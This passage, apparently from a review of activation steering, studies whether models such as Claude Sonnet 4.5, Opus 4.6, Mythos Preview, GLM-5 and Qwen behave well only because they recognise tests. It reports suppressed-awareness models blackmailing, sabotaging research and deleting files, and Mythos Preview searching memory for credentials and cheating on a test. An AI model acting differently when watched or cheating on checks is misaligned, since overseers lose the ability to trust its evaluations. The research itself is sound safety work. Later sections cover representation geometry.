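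A developer can find a direction for recognising a test, use steering to suppress it, and run the test again. If the model now misbehaves, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test. This reasoning holds only if the edit changes test recognition without separately changing how willing the model is to misbehave.

Steering has worked where researchers already knew how the model behaved in real use. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a program handles) to its Python code during evaluations but not in real use. Steering made it leave out the hints during evaluations too. Results vary in models that weren't deliberately trained to behave differently during evaluations. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning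 Models* (2025) found that steering Qwen3 away from test awareness doubled how often it carried out harmful tasks, while other models reacted differently.

### What happened in Claude Sonnet 4.5

When AI companies release a major model, they publish a system card that describes how they tested it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports steering with two kinds of vector. One came from contrast pairs, such as a sentence describing the assistant as an AI undergoing testing and another describing it as an AI having a conversation. The other came from sparse autoencoder features, such as one for "fake or suspicious content".

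Anthropic suppressed these vectors in three tests. The first used *honeypots*, scenarios that give the model a chance to misbehave without apparent consequences. In one honeypot, the model can delete incriminating files just before a compliance scan.

| Test | Unsteered model mentions being tested | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, test recognition suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
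|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

The 8–9% came from the most effective vectors, and most of the others gave between 0% and 5%. As a control, Anthropic steered with ten randomly chosen features of the same size, and none of them caused any misaligned actions. An earlier version of the model was more sensitive, and with some vectors it misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it recognises tests, but that its behaviour also improved for other reasons.

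The increase has other possible explanations. Steering may simply have degraded the model's reasoning, as Anthropic notes. In the compliance scenario, the steered model deleted the files without reasoning about whether it should. The vectors could also mix test recognition with ethics, although the contrast sentences describe nothing good or bad. Even if test recognition does reduce misbehaviour, the model need not be scheming, because noticing a test might just remind it of its principles.

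Anthropic also looked for the effect without steering, by measuring how active four test-related features were in 1,000 honeypot answers from the earlier version. Among answers that did not mention a test, the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. They seem to play a small part in the model's ordinary behaviour.

### Later Claude models

The effect of suppressing test recognition on misbehaviour did not grow steadily from model to model. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua points out that the suppression made Claude Opus 4.5 mention tests less often but hardly changed its misbehaviour. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, on prompts that resembled honeypots. Hua guesses that Opus 4.5's good behaviour therefore depended less on recognising tests.

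Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes four contrast vectors, some built with prompts from Hua's group. Anthropic subtracted them at every layer, at a tenth of the average length of a middle-layer activation. Much stronger steering produced garbled or odd text. The controls were vectors from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

Only one of the four vectors had a clear effect. Suppressing the vector for the contrast between testing and conversation moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits, where another AI model invents scenarios and tries to provoke misbehaviour. Most of the increase was in complying with harmful requests, and the resulting rate was higher than an unsteered Opus 4.5's but lower than Sonnet 4.5's. In tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed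 near zero whichever vector Anthropic used.

Those near-zero rates are less reassuring than they look, because the edit did not remove test recognition. Anthropic used an activation oracle, a model trained to describe activations in words, to look for unspoken recognition in the blackmail test. Steering almost stopped Opus 4.6 from mentioning the test, but the oracle still found fairly high rates of unspoken recognition. (Such oracles can invent details, so the exact rates may be off.)

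Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports a similar experiment on an early version of the model. Suppressing vectors for test awareness, for being monitored and for behaving differently when observed moderately increased misaligned behaviour, again mostly cooperation with misuse. No steered transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6.

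In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its activations still largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

It is also unclear what the vectors should capture. OpenAI found one of its models referring to the same scenario as both "the evaluation" and "the training environment". Steering with a vector that contrasts a test with a conversation might not remove a model's expectation of being graded. Changing the prompt may sometimes be simpler than steering. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that deleting metacognitive instructions, which ask a model to reflect on its own thinking, eliminated test awareness even in capable open-weight models.

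### A vector about bookshelves

The most serious challenge to these experiments came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its researchers repeated Anthropic's method on GLM-5, a large model with downloadable weights, using a scenario in which the model can blackmail someone. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary, describes the result without giving rates. One control vector, made from two sentences about placing a book on the top or the bottom shelf, changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector for test recognition.

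Suppose a model blackmails in 20% of runs, and in 50% after a developer adds a vector to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. If an equally large vector about bookshelves also raises the rate to 50%, then an arbitrary edit of that size is enough to produce the increase, and the experiment gives no reason to attribute it to the model no longer recognising the test. The 50% is then also a poor estimate of how the model would behave in real use, where nobody adds either vector.

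Controls can push behaviour in either direction, so their average effect is not an adequate baseline. If one control raises blackmail by 30 points and another lowers it by 30, their average effect is zero, but a 30-point change from the test vector would still be unremarkable. The test vector's effect has to be unusually large compared with the full range of control effects. Anthropic made this comparison in its audits of Sonnet 4.5, where the strongest effects clearly exceeded those of random features.

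The bookshelf vector also changed test recognition. GLM-5 usually resorted to blackmail when steered towards the bottom shelf. When steered towards the top shelf, it did not blackmail anyone, and it often said that it was in a test. So test recognition may still have affected whether the model blackmailed, because the "unrelated" vector happened to change it. Researchers could check this by removing whatever the bookshelf vector shares with the test vector and steering again. The institute's researchers think Anthropic's experiments probably do show models behaving better because they recognise tests, but they want more work before anyone relies on the results.

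*Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* measured a similar problem in Qwen3.6-27B, using a vector for whether a script or a person will grade the answer. Steering towards the script made the model more willing to kill someone in a fictional scenario. A reader then repeated some of the tests with separately built vectors and also tested a random vector of the same length. The table gives the reader's results at strengths of −0.3 and +0.3. Positive strengths of the grading vector steer towards the script.

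| Test | Grading vector, −0.3 | Grading vector, +0.3 | Random vector, −0.3 | Random vector, +0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder scenario | 14% | 84% | 54% | 36% |
| Leaking scenario | 34% | 92% | 94% | 48% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 88.1% | 79.6% | 85.3% | 85.7% |

Reversing the random vector changed the leaking rate by 46 points, compared with 58 for the grading vector, but had almost no effect on TruthfulQA. The grading vector's effect on leaking is therefore weak evidence about grading, while its effects on murder and TruthfulQA are stronger evidence.

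Random edits probably matter most when a model's decision is already close. With the random vector at a third of this strength, the rates of both kinds of misbehaviour were between 62% and 78%, so Qwen's choice was far from settled. The unsteered Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in Anthropic's honeypots, which may be why random features didn't make it misbehave. If so, developers need to run random controls for each model and test, because controls that have no effect in one offer little assurance about another.

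### When steering has the opposite effect

Anthropic also steered Mythos Preview with *emotion vectors*, using a method from its earlier work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It built each vector by having the model process stories about characters who feel a given emotion and contrasting the activations. These vectors represent the concept of an emotion, no matter who in the text feels it, and Anthropic does not treat them as evidence that the model feels anything.

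Anthropic tested how steering affects destructive actions, such as deleting files the user had not asked the model to delete. It took real coding sessions from an early version of the model, cut them off just before such an action, and let the model continue under steering. Vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" increased destructive actions. Vectors for frustration and paranoia reduced them, as did vectors for characters described as "perfectionist", "cautious" or "analytical".

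The emotions probably had this effect by changing how much the model deliberated. Steering toward negative emotions made it stop and reason more often before acting, while steering toward positive ones made it act right away. Anthropic describes no random controls for this experiment, but random disturbance would not explain why pleasant and unpleasant emotions had different effects. Without steering, too, positive-emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses to think.

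This doesn't mean that negative emotion vectors make a model safer in general. As Mythos Preview repeatedly failed at a task, its activations moved further along the desperation vector, then moved back once it cheated on the test.

In one session, the model lacked the credentials it needed and began searching the computer's memory for them. Suppressing a feature for "unsafe and risky code" stopped the search because the model kept to ordinary methods. Amplifying the feature also stopped it, because the model called the task unsafe and refused. In some other scenarios, moderate amplification made misbehaviour more common, while higher strengths mostly led to refusals. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and the idea that it is bad. A developer who tried only one strength could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about what the feature does.

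### Could models learn to resist steering?

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, an online essay, argues that steering will become less effective as models improve. A weak edit fails because the model's later layers correct for it, and a strong one makes the text incoherent. Steering works only at strengths between these two, and the essay predicts that this range will shrink to nothing. This would be a particular problem for safety tests, where developers try to make a model act on the false premise that it is not being tested.

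The essay's own experiment was a small test of whether steering could make Google's Gemma 3 models call the caracara, a kind of falcon, an owl. The smaller models gave the wrong answer, but the larger ones became incoherent first. On two more questions, tried on the three smallest models, the range of steering strengths that produced a coherent wrong answer also narrowed as model size increased.

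Models can also sometimes notice an edit. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added concept vectors to Claude's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 did so about 20% of the time under the best conditions. *Steering Awareness* (2025) made the task harder by injecting one concept while using a system prompt that gave a different one as the topic. Detection was still 70% at a strength of 2 and 84% at a strength of 16. The Qwen model with the grading vector sometimes correctly guessed what its vector was about.

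These results don't yet show that models will resist steering. The models were asked about an edit, which doesn't happen in an ordinary safety test. A model that notices an edit would also have to work out what the edit changed and correct for it. A model could instead resist an edit without noticing it. The essay suggests that large Gemma models resist because they store facts redundantly across many layers.

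Readers of the essay objected that it used the simplest kind of steering, with a vector from a single pair of words. One reported that a different method worked on Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion parameters, with no clear sign of a limit. The essay concedes that better methods might keep working as models become more capable, and that a well-known fact is probably harder to override than a vague impression of being in a test. Anthropic's results fit that last point. It used the same steering strength on Mythos Preview as on the less capable Opus 4.6, and both models mentioned tests less often without producing garbled text.

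## Why might no clean direction exist, and could experiments identify one?

Researchers may be unable to identify a single direction for a concept such as honesty for two reasons, which people often confuse. The model may not have one, which is a possible explanation when no steering vector reliably controls the related behaviour. Or the model may have one, but several different vectors control the behaviour equally well, so behaviour alone can't show which direction it is.

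### The formal hypothesis

A concept's "direction" can mean the step from one word's vector to another's, a probe's weights, or a steering vector. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out how the three are related in a model's last step. There the model compares the final vector for the text, $\lambda(x)$, with a stored vector $\gamma(y)$ for each token $y$:

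$$P(y \mid x) \propto e^{\lambda(x)\,\cdot\,\gamma(y)}$$

Take a concept with two values, such as male and female. It has a linear representation if all pairs of words that differ only in that concept differ in the same direction $\bar\gamma$. Then $\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king}) = a\,\bar\gamma$ for some positive number $a$, and likewise for "woman" and "man". Such a direction is automatically a probe, because the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are

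$$\lambda(x) \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big) = a\,\lambda(x) \cdot \bar\gamma$$

The matching steering vector $\bar\lambda$ has a positive dot product with $\bar\gamma$ and a dot product of zero with the direction of every concept that can vary independently, such as whether a word is English or French. Adding it makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" and leaves the odds between "king" and the French "roi" unchanged. The definition therefore requires generality, causal effect and specificity.

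Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, including verb tenses, plurals and pairs of languages. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction much better than the differences between random words. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. When the researchers added the male-to-female vector to the text "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word, while the odds of "King" over "king" hardly changed.

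*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work, points out that a definition based on word pairs covers only concepts that single-token pairs can express, and that nobody knows how to define "sycophancy" or "truthfulness" this way. Park and colleagues also don't address the middle layers, where most steering happens. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect next-token training to produce linear directions, but the proofs that Lee and colleagues surveyed apply only to the last layer.

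### Why angles depend on a choice

Training fixes the dot product between a text vector and a word vector, because the predictions depend on it, but not the angle between two word directions. Suppose the direction for gender is (1, 0) and the direction for language is (1, 1), so their cosine is 0.71. If we multiply the second number of every word vector by 10 and divide the second number of every text vector by 10, the predictions stay the same, but the directions become (1, 0) and (1, 10), and their cosine falls to 0.10.

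To measure angles, one must therefore choose an *inner product*, a rule for multiplying two vectors of which the ordinary dot product is one example. Park and colleagues chose a rule that should make independent concepts perpendicular:

$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle = \gamma^\top\, \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, \gamma'$$

Here $\text{Cov}(\gamma)$ describes how the word vectors vary across the vocabulary. Under this rule, a concept's probe and its steering vector become the same vector. Their theory allows a family of such rules, and they picked the simplest.

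The directions for most of the 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular, but this is weak evidence about meaning because *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found the same geometry in random word vectors that didn't come from a trained model. The steering results don't depend on this evidence.

The same freedom exists inside attention, which compares vectors called queries and keys to decide which earlier tokens to use. Yao and colleagues show that in standard attention, transforming the queries and keys in opposite ways doesn't change the model's output, so angles between queries have no fixed meaning. This transformation doesn't affect the residual stream, so it gives no reason to distrust cosines between residual stream vectors.

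### More concepts than dimensions

A model with 4,096 dimensions can have only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and it probably needs to represent many more concepts than that. *Superposition* is the idea that models store the extra concepts along directions that are not quite perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the networks gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

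In the pentagon, neighbouring corners have a cosine of 0.31 and the others −0.81. If only one feature is present, its own projection is 1 and no other exceeds 0.31, so a simple cut-off identifies it. If two features that aren't neighbours are present, each has a projection of only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the absent feature between them has a larger one, 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are present at once.

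Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that if a model stores $m$ concepts and at most $k$ are present in any text, about $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough for a linear probe to read each one, and nearly that many are necessary. The number of concepts can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the probe can be nonlinear, about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough. So a model could store a concept along a direction that no linear probe can read accurately.

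The vector that stores a concept can differ from the best probe for it. Suppose a model stores "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1). The probes (1, −1) and (0, 1) read "cat" and "happy" perfectly, respectively, because each is perpendicular to the other concept's stored vector. Adding the stored vector for "cat" raises the cat reading by 1 and leaves the happy reading unchanged. Adding the cat probe raises the cat reading by 2 but lowers the happy reading by 1. Steering with probe weights can therefore cause side effects that steering with the stored vector would avoid.

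A direction along which texts with a concept score high can even suppress that concept when added during steering. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) found such directions in the outputs of attention heads.

A concept can still have a single direction under superposition, as every feature in the pentagon does. But steering along that direction is less specific, because it also changes the activation's projections onto the other features' directions.

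### Concepts that need more than one dimension

Some concepts need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that are either statistically independent or never occur together. A feature combining latitude and longitude would be reducible because the two can vary independently, and so would a list of dog breeds, because a dog has only one breed.

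The main example is the days of the week, which several models represent in a circle. Tuesday and Sunday have the same projection onto a direction pointing at Monday, about 0.62 of Monday's. A slightly different direction would separate them, but no straight line can keep the days in calendar order and also put Sunday next to Monday.

To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Llama 3 8B got 29 of 49 weekday questions right, and 143 of 144 similar questions about months. The researchers then moved the model's position on the circle to another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the entire activation. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, so finding a shape in the activations doesn't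 show that the model can compute with it.

Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly closer to Tuesday, as if the circle were a continuous clock. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) retested this by measuring the shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and "very rainy" moved it about as far. Steering along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted. Steering by the same amount off the circle, along the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. The days still need two dimensions, but the circle seems to hold seven separate states, and time of day seems to have its own direction, almost perpendicular to the circle.

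Nobody knows how common such concepts are. Engels and colleagues examined 1,000 groups of sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 and found few clear cases beyond days, months and years. They can't tell whether few exist or their method misses them. The several directions that Ying and colleagues found for truth might form one such concept, but they might equally be redundant copies, since truth could be read from each of the five broad ones without the others.

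### When the same push has different effects

A concept's direction could also change with the input. For corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), *Curveball Steering* (2026) used a nonlinear method to compute a separate steering direction for each activation. The cosines between these directions and the overall difference of means formed several clusters, whereas they would have clustered around one value if one direction suited every input. A single vector therefore can't match all the directions well, although the clusters may partly reflect the nonlinear method.

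*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation for uneven results. Under this hypothesis, each concept has a fixed direction, but the directions can overlap. For a particular prompt, the difference between an activation that expresses the target concept and the original activation is the sum of contributions from several concepts. This difference is the *axis* of an imaginary cylinder around that prompt, and the parts of the contributions that point sideways from it cancel out.

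A steering vector averaged over many prompts never lies exactly along one prompt's axis, so it also pushes somewhat sideways, within what Gao and colleagues call the normal plane. In some sectors of that plane, the sideways push strengthens the target concept, while in others it strengthens competing concepts and delays the target. The same vector can therefore affect two prompts differently even if their axes look alike.

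Gao and colleagues prove that you can't tell from the axis which sectors help. When there are more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same difference. For example, if the concept vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the difference (1, 1) could come from the first two together or from the third alone.

Experiments on 100 AXBENCH concepts in Gemma-2B and LLaMA2-7B tested the effect of shrinking the sideways part of a steering vector. As predicted, the concept appeared only at higher strengths, but the text stayed coherent for longer. This shows that the sideways part matters, but it isn't strong evidence for a cylinder. Shrinking that part also shortens the whole vector, and a shorter vector would be expected to produce less of the concept and disrupt the text less.

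Another test compared pairs of prompts and found a correlation of −0.034 between the similarity of their difference vectors and the difference in the steering strength they needed. The hypothesis predicts no correlation, but the result would also fit a noisy judge or any other theory in which steering depends on something the difference vectors don't contain. The result is evidence against the simple view that similar difference vectors guarantee similar effects, but it gives little reason to prefer this hypothesis to the other explanations.

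### Why behaviour can't single out one vector

Suppose now that a steering vector $v$ works. Venkatesh and Kurapath prove that infinitely many others should work as well. Let $o(h)$ be the list of scores the model gives to all possible next tokens when the activation is $h$. For a small strength $\alpha$,

$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v$$

where the matrix $J$ contains the rate at which each score changes with each number in the activation. If some other vector $v_0$ has no first-order effect, then $J v_0 = 0$ and

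$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

so $v$ and $v + v_0$ steer alike. If only the first coordinate affects the output, for example, then (1, 0) and (1, 5) have the same effect, although their cosine is just 0.20.

The proof needs a $v_0$ that changes no token's score, and such a vector might not exist. A vocabulary has far more than 4,096 tokens, so $J$ has enough rows for every direction to change at least one token's score slightly. But most experiments measure only one number, such as how polite the text is. To first order, that number changes by $g \cdot v$, where $g$ is its rate of change along each coordinate. Vectors perpendicular to $g$ leave it unchanged, and they span 4,095 of the 4,096 dimensions. Many different vectors must therefore have the same small effect on politeness for a given prompt, though their other effects may differ.

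One practical limit on this argument is that $J$ depends on the prompt. Suppose the output depends only on the first coordinate for one prompt and only on the second coordinate for another. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) then have the same effect on the first prompt, but effects of 0 and 5 on the second. Each additional prompt can rule out more candidates.

Steering strength also limits what an experiment can show, because two vectors with nearly equal effects at low strength can have very different effects at full strength. Suppose the output is the first coordinate plus a tenth of the square of the second, and steering starts from (0, 0), where the second coordinate has no first-order effect. Steering with (1, 0) and (1, 5) gives outputs of 0.01 and 0.01025 at a strength of 0.01, but 1 and 3.5 at full strength.

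### Did the experiments test this?

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They computed each vector from 50 contrast pairs, added a random vector perpendicular to it, and compared the trait scores of texts steered with and without the addition. They measured the effect with Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of scores, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random additions per trait, $d$ averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

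These small values may reflect the size of the addition more than any property of the model. The random vectors had length 1, while $v$ kept its original length, which the paper doesn't report. If $v$ had a length of 10, adding one of them would turn it by less than 6 degrees, which is too little to expect a noticeable change.

An appendix uses additions as long as $v$ itself, and the result there points the other way. In Qwen, steering for formality moved the next-token scores by a distance of 43.7, and the perpendicular addition moved them by a further 40.9. Across all traits and both models, the addition had between 54% and 105% of the effect of steering itself. Such vectors clearly aren't ones the later layers ignore. (Some of the movement may be harmless, since raising every token's score equally leaves the probabilities unchanged.)

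Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that adding a perpendicular vector to $v$ changed the scores less than replacing $v$ with a random vector did, with ratios between 0.47 and 0.73. A ratio of about 0.71 would be expected from geometry alone, because adding a perpendicular vector of equal length moves the edit by one length of $v$, while replacing $v$ with a random vector moves it by about √2 lengths. Qwen's ratios were all between 0.67 and 0.73. Llama's were lower, so they may reflect something more than geometry.

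Their estimate of how many directions the model doesn't use has a similar weakness. They found that activations from 200 prompts varied noticeably along only 57 to 63 directions in Llama. With one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can't vary along more than 199 directions, so the sample couldn't show variation along most directions, however many the model uses. Pushing activations along a direction in which they don't normally vary may also affect the output.

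The comparison of two extraction methods, a difference of means and a first principal component, may be weaker evidence than it first appears. The steered texts differed by at most 0.25 in Cohen's $d$ despite the low cosines between the vectors, but the paper's tables don't give the unsteered scores, so neither vector may have had much effect. The most extreme pair, the two sentiment vectors for Llama, illustrates this problem. Their cosine was −0.54, so they pointed in partly opposite directions, yet the scores differed by only 0.19. If one vector made the text more cheerful, the other would more likely make it gloomier.

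In a further test on familiar prompts, $d$ reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, far above the threshold. The paper attributes this to noisy classifiers, but more noise increases the spread that $d$ divides by, which normally makes $d$ smaller. These results don't affect the mathematical point, but the experiments don't show that large, visibly different edits are interchangeable in practice.

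### Different vectors, one shared component

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports vectors for autonomy, tool use, persistence, attitude to risk and deference. No two vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.086, yet they affected overlapping behaviours, which the paper describes as a single axis of agency. It concludes that this axis isn't one direction in activation space and that several distinct edits lead to the same behaviour.

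Low cosines between vectors don't rule out a shared direction. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with (0.71, 0.71), and that diagonal could cause both effects. If five vectors each have a cosine of 0.29 with a common direction and share nothing else, their cosines with one another are 0.29², or about 0.08. A single direction for agency could therefore still cause all of the vectors' effects.

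A researcher could test this by estimating the shared component, removing it from each vector, rescaling what remains to the original length, and steering again. If the vectors stop working, they depended on a common direction. If they still work, the model can produce the same behaviour in several ways. That would resemble what Soligo and colleagues saw with misalignment, where two nearly perpendicular vectors led to partly similar activations in later layers.

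### What could narrow the choice?

*Agreement across prompts and layers* is the easiest check to run. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) computed vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning reveal what influenced its answer. In Gemma-3 12B, where steering worked, the vectors for three of four kinds of cue had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, despite coming from layers as far apart as 12 and 41. But in Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different datasets had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 and no effect on behaviour. Agreement can come from something that all the training prompts share, as Braun found when adding the same instruction to every contrast pair.

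Disagreement between layers doesn't settle whether a clean direction exists either. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a vector at each layer to improve a model's reasoning. The vectors at most layers gave similar gains, but apparently through different mechanisms, because the change that an early vector caused in the final layers didn't match the vectors trained there. So a behaviour can have a good steering direction at each of many layers without these being a single direction carried through the model.

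Tracing how later layers use a direction can show that it works for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this happens when researchers copy one component of an activation from another run. Suppose an activation has three numbers. The first tracks the concept but later layers ignore it, the second is always 0, and the third carries the concept. The output is twice the second number plus the third, so a text with activation (1, 0, 1) gives an output of 1, and a text with activation (3, 0, 3) gives 3.

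Suppose we now copy only the component along (0.71, 0.71, 0) from the second text into the first. The activation becomes (2, 1, 1) and the output becomes 3, as if we had copied the concept. But the edit worked by switching on the second number, which the model never uses by itself. The suggested test is to remove the ignored part of the direction, leaving (0, 1, 0), and copy again. The two texts don't differ along that direction, so the effect disappears. Others dispute how to interpret such cases, and a caveat in the paper is that rotating the axes in its toy example can make the misleading direction the faithful one.

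*Matched controls* show how large an effect should be before it counts, as unrelated and random vectors did in the safety tests of GLM-5 and Qwen. When one component of an activation is copied, *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses the effect of copying the whole activation as the control. The paper studies distributed alignment search, the method Nguyen and Tan used for race. In a small Qwen model judging film reviews, copying the component along one learned direction just before the output changed the answer three times as much as copying the whole activation.

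A bigger effect is not, by itself, better evidence that a direction is the right one. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to first order, the effects of an activation's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If the part along the sentiment direction has three times the total effect, the rest must contribute minus two times the total, so the method has picked out a part whose effect the model normally cancels. Most of the excess effect disappeared when they trained the direction to match the whole activation's effect instead of rewarding larger effects.

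Sparsity narrows the choice by assuming that two texts usually differ in only a few concepts. Suppose some pairs of texts differ by (1, 0) and others by (0, 1). The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) can also describe these differences, but each difference then requires both vectors instead of one. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) uses this assumption to recover steering vectors, though not their order or lengths. It also shows that a weaker guarantee that allows concepts to mix isn't enough, because each recovered vector could then change every concept. But the assumption can fail, for example when politeness and formality always change together in the data, in which case the sparsest description has one vector for both.

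### What would show that no direction exists?

As with truth probes, failing to find a direction doesn't prove that none exists. A fair test needs varied training data and evaluation in contexts that weren't used for training. It should also compare the single direction with separate directions for each context, and with a subspace of two or three dimensions.

If the subspace works in the new contexts but no single direction does, however varied the training data, that is good evidence that the concept needs several dimensions at that layer, as the days of the week do. If only the separate directions work, the concept's direction probably varies with the context. If several directions each work in every context, the researcher has to tell them apart by comparing what else each one changes, on more prompts and at greater steering strengths, because vectors with the same effect on one trait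 can differ in these ways.
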